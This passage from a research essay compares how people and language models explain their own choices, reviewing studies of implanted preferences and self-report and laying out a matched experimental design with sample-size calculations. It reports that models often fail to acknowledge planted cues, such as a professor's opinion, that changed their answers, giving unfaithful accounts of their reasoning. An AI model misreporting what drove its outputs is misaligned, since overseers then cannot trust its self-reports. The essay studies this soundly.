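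Morris and colleagues also fitted a single regression to all their participants' weights, which is nearer to the calculation for the models:

| | Average of separate correlations | Single regression | Single regression, without people who used one attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Homes, new choices for each person | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
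| GPT-4o, before reporting training | | 0.54 | |
| GPT-4o-mini, before reporting training | | 0.50 | |

On this measure, the models fall within the range for people, and the apparent advantage of 0.80 over 0.54 shrinks or disappears. The calculations still differ, because the human regression lets the relationship vary between people and attributes, so we can't conclude that people and models are equally accurate. The table does show that the choice of statistic can change the human figures by more than the apparent gap between people and models.

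The last column matters because random weights seldom give a model a preference simple enough to depend on one decisive attribute. People also had nine attributes to report, while models had five. Having more attributes gives a person more chances for error, but also more attributes they can correctly say they ignored. When Morris and colleagues kept only each person's three most important attributes, the average correlations fell to 0.71 in the first study of homes and 0.42 in the study of films, but the average in the second study of homes was still 0.80.

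The reports also differed between people and models. Each person reported once, after making 100 choices that they could remember. The models' figures are averages of ten reports, which removes some random error, but the models had no earlier choices to look back on.

The people also had their own preferences, while the models had implanted ones. Plunkett and colleagues partly address this by testing the models on 100 characters who were not in the preference training, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The correlations were 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini, rising to 0.71 and 0.70 after reporting training. These weights were not implanted, but they are still guesses about a character. They also bring back the problem that random weights were meant to solve, because a model can use common sense both to choose Valjean's cereal and to say what he would care about.

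### Two controls that answer different questions

GPT-4o's correlation was 0.44 higher than that of the model without preference training. People's correlations were only 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films than those of observers who tried to infer their weights. These margins don't show that models have more inside knowledge than people, because the model without preference training had no information about the random preferences assigned to Macbeth, whereas each observer had seen all of a person's choices.

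The untrained model controls for background knowledge, and the observers control for inference from behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues had no equivalent of the observers, such as another model that reads the trained model's choices and estimates the weights. This omission matters less than it would in a study of people, because the trained model could not see its choices when reporting. But without such a control, we cannot tell whether the model's reports were more accurate than an outsider's.

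Neither control shows how the model produced its report. Plunkett and colleagues accept that training a model to choose in a certain way might also have taught it to describe itself that way, without the model inspecting its own workings. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) credit the study with strong controls against guessing from the prompt but raise the same possibility. They also showed why outside comparisons are useful by re-examining an earlier test, in which models had learned to predict labels calculated from their own internal activity. This looked like introspection, but simple classifiers given only the input text predicted the labels about as well or better.

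### How long the model trained

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the preference training on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and tested them along the way. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, chose well long before it reported well:

| | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of its choices with the intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
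| Correlation of its reports with its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model received no training in reporting its preferences. At step 1,000 it could hardly describe them, but by step 3,000 it was about as accurate as the people choosing homes. These accuracy figures are averages over characters, so they are more comparable to the human per-person figures than the pooled figures are.

However, the 0.83 comes from the best of 15 combinations of training settings that Atkinson and colleagues tried, judged by the average of choice accuracy and report accuracy. Selecting the best one was sensible, because they wanted to compare an accurate reporter with an inaccurate one, but it makes 0.83 a poor estimate of what such training usually produces. The smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose nearly as well but reported badly. Two of them ended with negative correlations, which the researchers cannot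 explain.

They also looked for evidence that an accurate report came from the same source as the choice. For 32 new characters, they trained small sets of additional weights on top of the accurate and inaccurate versions, and measured how much each part contributed to choosing and to reporting. The patterns of contribution to the two tasks had an average similarity of 0.34 in accurate reporters and 0.08 in inaccurate ones. The groups overlap, so the measure can't establish whether an individual model's reports and choices share a source. An accurate reporter with low similarity might be what the researchers call a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer for unrelated reasons. That would be confabulation under Bortolotti's preferred definition, but a success in every correlation in this section.

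Models do less well in some other tests of self-report. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied preferences that nobody had implanted and found that the attribute a model named as most important did not always match the one that best explained its choice. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read descriptions of situations and predicted their own behaviour. Their direct predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. The correlation rose to 0.22 when models were asked which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour, but a control question about AI assistants in general suggested that even this reflected little knowledge specific to the model. Weights for five labelled attributes may be unusually easy to report.

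### Other studies of people and models together

No study from 2026 appears to give people and models the same choice, with a known cause, and then ask both to explain it, though several do part of this.

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play the same game, with matching instructions. Players sampled four buttons and had to work out which one was biased towards red. People succeeded about 61% of the time, similar to the best models. The researchers compared how well each group gathered and used evidence, so the results cover players' decisions but not their explanations of those decisions.

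*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) adapted a human decision task for models and used people's behaviour as a baseline. The task varied planted causes (defaults, suggestions and highlighted information) and measured how they changed decisions. That measurement is half of what a test of confabulation needs.

Two other comparisons collected explanations. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models with people on risky choices, and asked the models for reasons to see whether explaining a choice changed it. Researchers writing in *Scientific American* describe asking models to rate the reliability of news headlines and justify their ratings. The models' ratings often agreed with people's, but the models cited patterns in the wording, whereas people relied on outside facts and experience. Because the cause of each rating is unknown, this difference can't show whose reasons were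 false.

| Study | What people and models share | What differs or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wu | Pairs from the same dataset; a false account of an earlier choice | Swapped text for people, a false statement for models; earlier answer visible only to models; different questions and scoring |
| Plunkett and colleagues, beside Morris and colleagues | Choices between two options; reported weights checked against choices | Characters' preferences, mostly implanted, against people's own; five attributes against nine; ten reports against one; pooled against per-person correlations; untrained-model control against observer control |
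| Atkinson and colleagues, beside Morris and colleagues | As above, with correlations averaged over characters or people | Implanted preferences; five attributes against nine; training settings chosen partly for accurate reports |
| Guiomar and colleagues | The same game and matching instructions | Compares decisions, not explanations |
| Cherep | A human decision task with planted causes | Measures influence on decisions, not reports of it |
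| *Mind the (DH) Gap!* | Risky choices | Uses explanations to test their effect on choices, not their accuracy |
| Scientific American | Reliability ratings with reasons | No known cause against which to check the reasons |

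## Designing a matched study step by step

A matched study would give people and a model the same tasks, plant causes of equal strength, ask both for an explanation in the same way and score the answers by the same rules. Psychologists who compare people with machines on other abilities have already solved parts of this problem, and a researcher could use their methods to build such a study.

### Fair tests for people and machines

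Babies drop their toys as though gravity were news to them. But when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses this example to separate what someone knows from what a test allows them to show. A difference between people and machines may likewise come from the testing conditions, and Firestone describes three ways to find out:

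- *Limit the machine as people are limited.* Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat can make an image classifier label it a dog, while people see no change. When researchers made classifiers view images through a simulated retina, the changes that still fooled them also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
- *Limit people as the machine is limited.* Some classifiers label certain patterns of noise "crossword puzzle", but they have to pick from a fixed list of labels. People who had to pick from such labels too agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict.
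- *Use different materials that do the same job.* Psychologists who study reward give water to rodents, stickers to children and money to adults.

A fair comparison can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some words but never learned the grammar.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe a case closer to the present one in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in heavily nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

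*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) took the opposite approach and removed help from the people. Each participant answered a single test question before answering the questions that checked whether they were qualified. Removing help is usually safer in a study of explanations, because a worked example of a good explanation would show respondents what to mention.

### 1. State the target

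Researchers could measure how often false explanations occur in ordinary use, or how likely they are once an influence of a given strength has changed an answer.

To measure how often people and models confabulate, researchers would have to sample ordinary situations along with whatever influences occur there. They shouldn't equalize those influences, because if users make more leading remarks to chatbots than sales staff make to shoppers, that difference is part of what the study is measuring. They would also need to know the real cause of each choice without having planted it, and they can't rerun a person's choice to find it.

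The design below measures susceptibility, which is easier to measure because the experimenter can introduce the cause. It is also probably what people mean when they ask whether models are "worse than us".

The target should also specify which people and which model are being compared. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. A model's name may not be specific enough. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites evidence that GPT-4's performance on several tasks shifted substantially between its March and June 2023 versions, so researchers should fix the exact version and record the dates.

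### 2. Sample the tasks before seeing results

Researchers first define a population of tasks, such as choosing one of four flats, phones, films or evening courses from current listings. A program then draws tasks at random, before anyone has seen how people or the model respond.

Psychologists usually treat their participants as a sample but their materials as fixed. According to *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), analyses seldom account for the sampling of materials. This omission can dramatically inflate the rate of false positives, according to *The generalizability crisis*. In a study with only a few tasks, one odd task can create a difference that would disappear with a different set of tasks.

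Wells and Windschitl add in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that narrow materials can change what an experiment measures. If every planted cause is a professor's opinion, for example, the study may reveal more about deference to professors than about self-knowledge. The researchers should therefore also sample several kinds of planted cause.

Reusing existing AI benchmarks would save work, but their answer keys don't always match what people think. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people 30 random items from each of nine benchmarks on topics such as humour and morality. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, about whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

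Choices among flats have no correct answer, so the researchers don't have to decide whether the cue should point to a right or a wrong one. But respondents may have only weak preferences, so they can rate their confidence in each choice, as Ying and colleagues' participants did. The researchers can then report settled and unsettled choices separately.

### 3. Plant causes of equal strength

If researchers show everyone the same cue in the same words, which is the simplest policy, they may end up comparing explanations of quite different sets of choices. For example, a remark that changes 10% of people's answers might change 40% of a model's.

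The alternative is to equate the cue's effect, which requires a cue whose strength can be varied, such as "7 of the last 10 people chose flat C". In a pilot with separate tasks, the researchers look for the number that changes one answer in five in each group. If that number is 9 out of 10 for people and 6 out of 10 for the model, the main study uses those two numbers for their respective groups.

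To find out which answers the cue changed, both groups make every choice twice:

1. In the first session, nobody sees a cue.
2. A week later, when people should have forgotten most of their choices, they choose again, this time with cues on most tasks.
3. The model makes the same two sets of choices in separate conversations.

A program randomly picks which option each cue favours, as Luo and colleagues did with their hints. With four options, the cue will favour the respondent's earlier choice about a quarter of the time, so it has to change about 27% of answers on the other trials to change 20% overall. The observer control depends on the trials where the cue agreed with the earlier choice.

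### 4. Equate access to the earlier choice

A person remembers making a choice, but a model has only the text in its conversation. This difference affected Wu's study and the comparison between Plunkett and colleagues' models and Morris and colleagues' participants.

It is better to show the choice to both groups while they explain it. The four flats, the cue and the chosen option stay on the person's screen and in the model's conversation. This makes the task easier than explaining a choice in everyday life, but equally so for both groups. Hiding the choice from both wouldn't make them equal, because the model would have nothing left to explain.

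Hidden reasoning is harder to match between people and models. If the researchers delete a model's chain of thought before asking for an explanation, the model has less to go on than a person who remembers some of her thoughts. If they keep it, the model has a word-for-word record, which no person has. People could take notes while choosing and keep them, but taking notes may change how they choose. Since model runs are cheap, I would test the model both with and without its reasoning. If the difference from people is in the same direction both times, access to the reasoning doesn't explain it.

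### 5. Ask the same question at the same delay

Both groups see the same request straight after each choice, for instance: "What led you to choose this flat? List everything that affected your choice, whether or not it was a good reason." The second sentence discourages people from answering as Swati did, with a justification instead of a cause. It also makes omissions easier to score, because an explanation that leaves out an influence is then wrong and not just brief.

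A direct question, such as "Did other people's choices affect yours?", gives firmer evidence, because a denial is plainly false if the cue changed the answer. But it reveals what the study is about, so it should come only on the last few trials.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that comparisons become uneven when people get instructions, practice trials and attention checks while models get only the bare task. In this study, people and models get the same instructions and two practice choices with an obvious cause, such as a choice between identical flats at very different rents. Neither group gets a sample answer.

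People will also learn from being asked. After explaining a few choices they may start watching for cues, while a model that begins a new conversation for each task will not. Lin advises researchers to limit the length of conversations or reset them, because earlier text can alter later responses. That is good advice for studying a model alone, but in a matched study it removes the effect of earlier tasks from the model and not from people. Researchers can instead give the model each person's tasks, in the same order, in one conversation, or they can give each person very few tasks.

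### 6. Add trials without a cue, and observers for both groups

Some of the tasks in the second session have no cue, or only a neutral remark of the same length. These tasks show how often answers change for reasons other than the cue, so that researchers can correct for chance.

Observers then try to explain the same choices, as in Morris and colleagues' study. Each observer sees the flats, the cue and the final choice, and says what led to the choice.

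How often observers credit the cue is not informative by itself, since the cue is in plain view and anyone could guess that it mattered. The useful comparison is between two kinds of trial that look identical to an observer. Either the cue favoured flat C and the respondent switched to C, or the cue favoured flat C and the respondent had already preferred it. With invented numbers, the results might be:

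| | Choosers who credit the cue | Observers who credit the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Cue changed the answer | 60% | 50% |
| Cue agreed with the earlier answer | 20% | 45% |
| Difference | 40 points | 5 points |

These choosers know something the observers don't. A chooser who credited the cue every time would score 100% in the top row but show no self-knowledge, because the difference would be zero.

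A matched study should use several observers, both people and other models, and compare the chooser with the best of them. Singh and colleagues describe a test by Binder and colleagues, in which a model counts as introspecting if it predicts its own behaviour better than another model with the same information. They also cite critics who find this too weak and want a model's self-reports to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same effort. Comparing the chooser with the best of several observers partly meets this stricter standard. A second copy of the same model would be a poor outsider, because it could work out what it would have chosen itself. Having people and models observe each other's choices would also show whether one group is simply better at explaining choices.

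### 7. Score without knowing the source

Scorers who know which explanations came from a model may judge them more harshly or more leniently. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that researchers have examined machines' performance sceptically but have seldom examined how they select and score the people in the comparison. It warns that researchers may therefore measure machines against an inflated idea of human ability.

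Removing the names won't hide whether a person or the model wrote an explanation if people write "cheap and near my work" and the model writes three tidy paragraphs. A limit of 40 words for everyone would help. Alternatively, an assistant could turn each explanation into a plain list of claimed influences for the scorers to judge, although this might lose a hedge such as "maybe a little". Either way, the researchers need to measure the scorers' errors on people's explanations and on the model's separately, so that they can correct both rates.

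The researchers should score only the explanation that each respondent gives. They can record any mention of the cue in the model's hidden reasoning in a separate column. Because a person explains each choice only once, a model that is run several times on a task should get the average of its scores. It should not get credit just for mentioning the cue in one run.

### 8. Fix the analysis and report every trial

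Before collecting the main data, the researchers publish the tasks, cues, scoring rules and analysis. Lin points out that cheap model data makes it tempting to try many prompts and settings and then report the best result. To prevent this, the researchers name one main comparison, or a few with a statistical correction for multiple comparisons, and label everything else exploratory. If they need a pilot to choose the cue's strength, they can register the plan before the pilot and again before the main study.

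The report then gives both the conditional and the overall rate of false explanations, with the counts behind them. It should also list the remaining differences between the two tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for this. It also calls for the number of people in the comparison group, and for a reason if their results use a different summary statistic from the model's. Meeting that last requirement would have exposed the mismatch between averaged and pooled correlations in the research on attribute weights.

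### How many people the study needs

Suppose one group leaves out the cue in 40% of the explanations of changed answers and the other does so in 30%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference with the usual 5% significance test. If every answer were independent, each group would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70) / (0.40 − 0.30)² = 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01 ≈ 353 changed answers

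The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

Answers from the same person are not independent, because some people are more forthcoming than others. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how alike two answers from one person tend to be, from 0 for no more alike than answers from different people to 1 for identical. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, gives the survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the extra answers needed when each person supplies an average of m:

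design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

With ten changed answers per person and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9. The study then needs 353 × 1.9 ≈ 670 changed answers, or 67 people. If the cue changes one answer in five, each person has to make 50 choices with a cue to supply ten changed answers.

Fifty is a lot. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* reminds researchers that people tire over many trials and algorithms don't. Adding 25 choices without a cue makes 75 in the second session, and at a minute each that takes an hour and a quarter. Shorter sessions need more people but fewer choices in total:

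| Choices with a cue, per person | Changed answers per person | Design effect | People needed | Choices with a cue, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1.9 | 67 | 3,350 |
| 25 | 5 | 1.4 | 99 | 2,475 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 194 | 1,940 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 353 | 1,765 |

Ten choices with a cue seems a sensible compromise, since it also gives people less time to work out what the study is about.

All these numbers are optimistic. Suppose another 5% of answers move to the favoured option by chance, and nobody credits the cue for them. The observed omission rates become 52% and 44%, so the difference to detect falls from 10 points to 8, and the version with 50 choices needs about 105 people instead of 67. Scoring errors reduce the difference further.

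Comparing the overall rates also takes a larger sample. If the cue changes a fifth of the answers in both groups, omission rates of 40% and 30% among changed answers become 8% and 6% among all trials with a cue. Detecting that difference would take about 2,550 independent trials per group, compared with 1,765 for the conditional rates. With 1,765 trials per group, the chance of detecting it is about 64%. The researchers therefore have to decide in advance which rate is the main outcome.

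### Why repeated runs are not extra subjects

Running one model 67 times is not equivalent to testing 67 people. The runs differ only through chance and whatever the researcher changes in the prompt, whereas people differ in their tastes, habits and candour. Lin uses the term *pseudoreplication* for analysing responses from such runs as though they came from independent participants. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calculates that counting rows of data as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold for one of its measurements.

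What repeated runs can and can't do is clearer in the mathematics of Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population. If a model answers n questions K times each, the variance of its average score is

(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

More runs reduce only the variance within questions. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within them is 1/6. Running each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, running it six times cuts it by five-ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. If omission rates varied across tasks in the same way, 50 tasks could never give more precision than 150 tasks run once, and the researchers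 need the precision of 353 tasks run once.

Setting the model's temperature to zero to make each run the same doesn't solve this. In a true-or-false version of Miller's example, it turns every uncertain question into a right or wrong answer, which raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Miller recommends leaving the temperature unchanged.

Using the same tasks for everyone also reduces the number of effectively independent answers from people. Suppose all 67 people see the same 50 tasks, and differences between tasks account for another tenth of the variation in whether explanations leave out the cue. The 670 changed answers are then equivalent to only about 213 independent ones. If the same is true of the model's answers, the chance of detecting the difference falls from 80% to about 59%. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the margin of error in real data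 from a reading test with several questions on each passage.

The remedy is to draw new tasks for each person, as Morris and colleagues did in their second study of homes, and give each person's list to the model once. Every task then has one human answer and one model answer. The 67 model conversations contain 3,350 different tasks with a cue, so they support a conclusion about how this model explains choices of this kind.

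Giving both groups the same tasks can also make the comparison more precise, because a task that is hard to explain may be hard for both. In another of Miller's examples, two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions. Miller says comparing them question by question reduces the variance of the difference by a third, but the formula in the same passage gives a reduction of one half. This benefit applies mainly to the overall rates. If the cue changes a fifth of each group's answers independently, it changes both groups' answers on only 4% of tasks, which leaves few pairs for comparing the conditional rates.

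Drawing a conclusion about language models in general would require testing many models and counting each as one unit. *GYROval* warns that with 11 to 20 models, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. Lin advises treating results from fewer than five models as a description of those models only. Models from one developer may share much of their training, so ten of them probably provide less information than ten independent models.

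### Whether equal strength needs different cues

Firestone's view that equal treatment sometimes requires different materials would answer a critic who objects that people who see "9 of the last 10" and a model that sees "6 of the last 10" are not taking the same test. In one experiment, people's ability to recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph fell sharply below a certain patch size, while a machine's declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches chosen for the machine, its accuracy fell sharply too. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, similarly warn that a human point of reference can bias how researchers interpret such results.

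That reply doesn't fully answer the critic, because cues differ in how readily respondents mention them as well as in strength. In *Lie to Me*, the professor's opinion changed more answers than the hint hidden in metadata (34% against 26%), but models acknowledged the opinion less often (53.9% against 69.9%). If people had seen one of these cues and models the other, matching the cues' strength would not have made the comparison fair.

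Using one kind of remark with an adjustable number removes most of this problem. The researchers can check for the rest by including some trials on which both groups see the same number. If the same group omits the cue more often both on those trials and on the trials where the cue is equally strong for both groups, the choice of number doesn't explain the result. If the order reverses, they have to report both results and can't rank the groups. If no number changes one answer in five in both groups, they need a different cue.

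### Whether people and models read the question alike

Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's performance, and people misread questions too. Lin describes a test in which GPT-4 seemed unable to recognise a social blunder when researchers asked whether the speaker had known something, but succeeded when they asked whether it was more likely that the speaker had known or had not. GPT-4 had apparently avoided committing to an answer, so the first question measured caution rather than understanding.

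In some research, the experimenter can avoid asking the model a question. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Hu and Frank, who tested whether models knew that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". Asking for a verdict often made models look worse than comparing the probabilities they gave to the two sentences. Researchers studying confabulation have to ask, because they are measuring the verbal report itself.

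The design partly answers this objection. Randomly assigning several wordings of the question to both groups shows whether the result depends on one phrase. The practice choices can also reveal differences in interpretation. If the model names the rent 95% of the time when two flats are otherwise identical, and people do so only 70% of the time, the groups are probably reading the question differently. But even if the groups score equally on obvious causes, they may understand the question differently when the cause is less respectable. Lin requires evidence that a measure works equivalently in people and models before anyone interprets a difference between their scores, and two practice choices are far from enough evidence.

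### Whether one set of tasks can suit both

A person may have to live in the flat she chooses, but the model won't, and it is unclear what its "own" preference for a flat would be. The researchers could make the task more alike for both groups by asking them to choose for somebody else, such as a nurse who works nights and has a small child. That version no longer tests whether people know their own tastes, which may be what they know best. Running both versions and reporting the results separately is more informative than averaging them.

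This is enough for susceptibility. The conclusion covers only the kinds of task that the researchers sampled, so the tasks don't have to be typical of what either group usually does, but they do need to make sense to both. A study of phones and evening courses would not show what happens with medical advice or computer code, which other researchers could study next.

The objection succeeds for frequency in ordinary use. Chatbots don't face many of the choices people make every day, and they answer questions that most people never meet. Researchers could estimate a rate for each in its own setting if they found a way to learn the causes of people's everyday choices. But a difference between those rates would reflect both how well each explains itself and what each had to explain, and no choice of tasks could separate the two effects.
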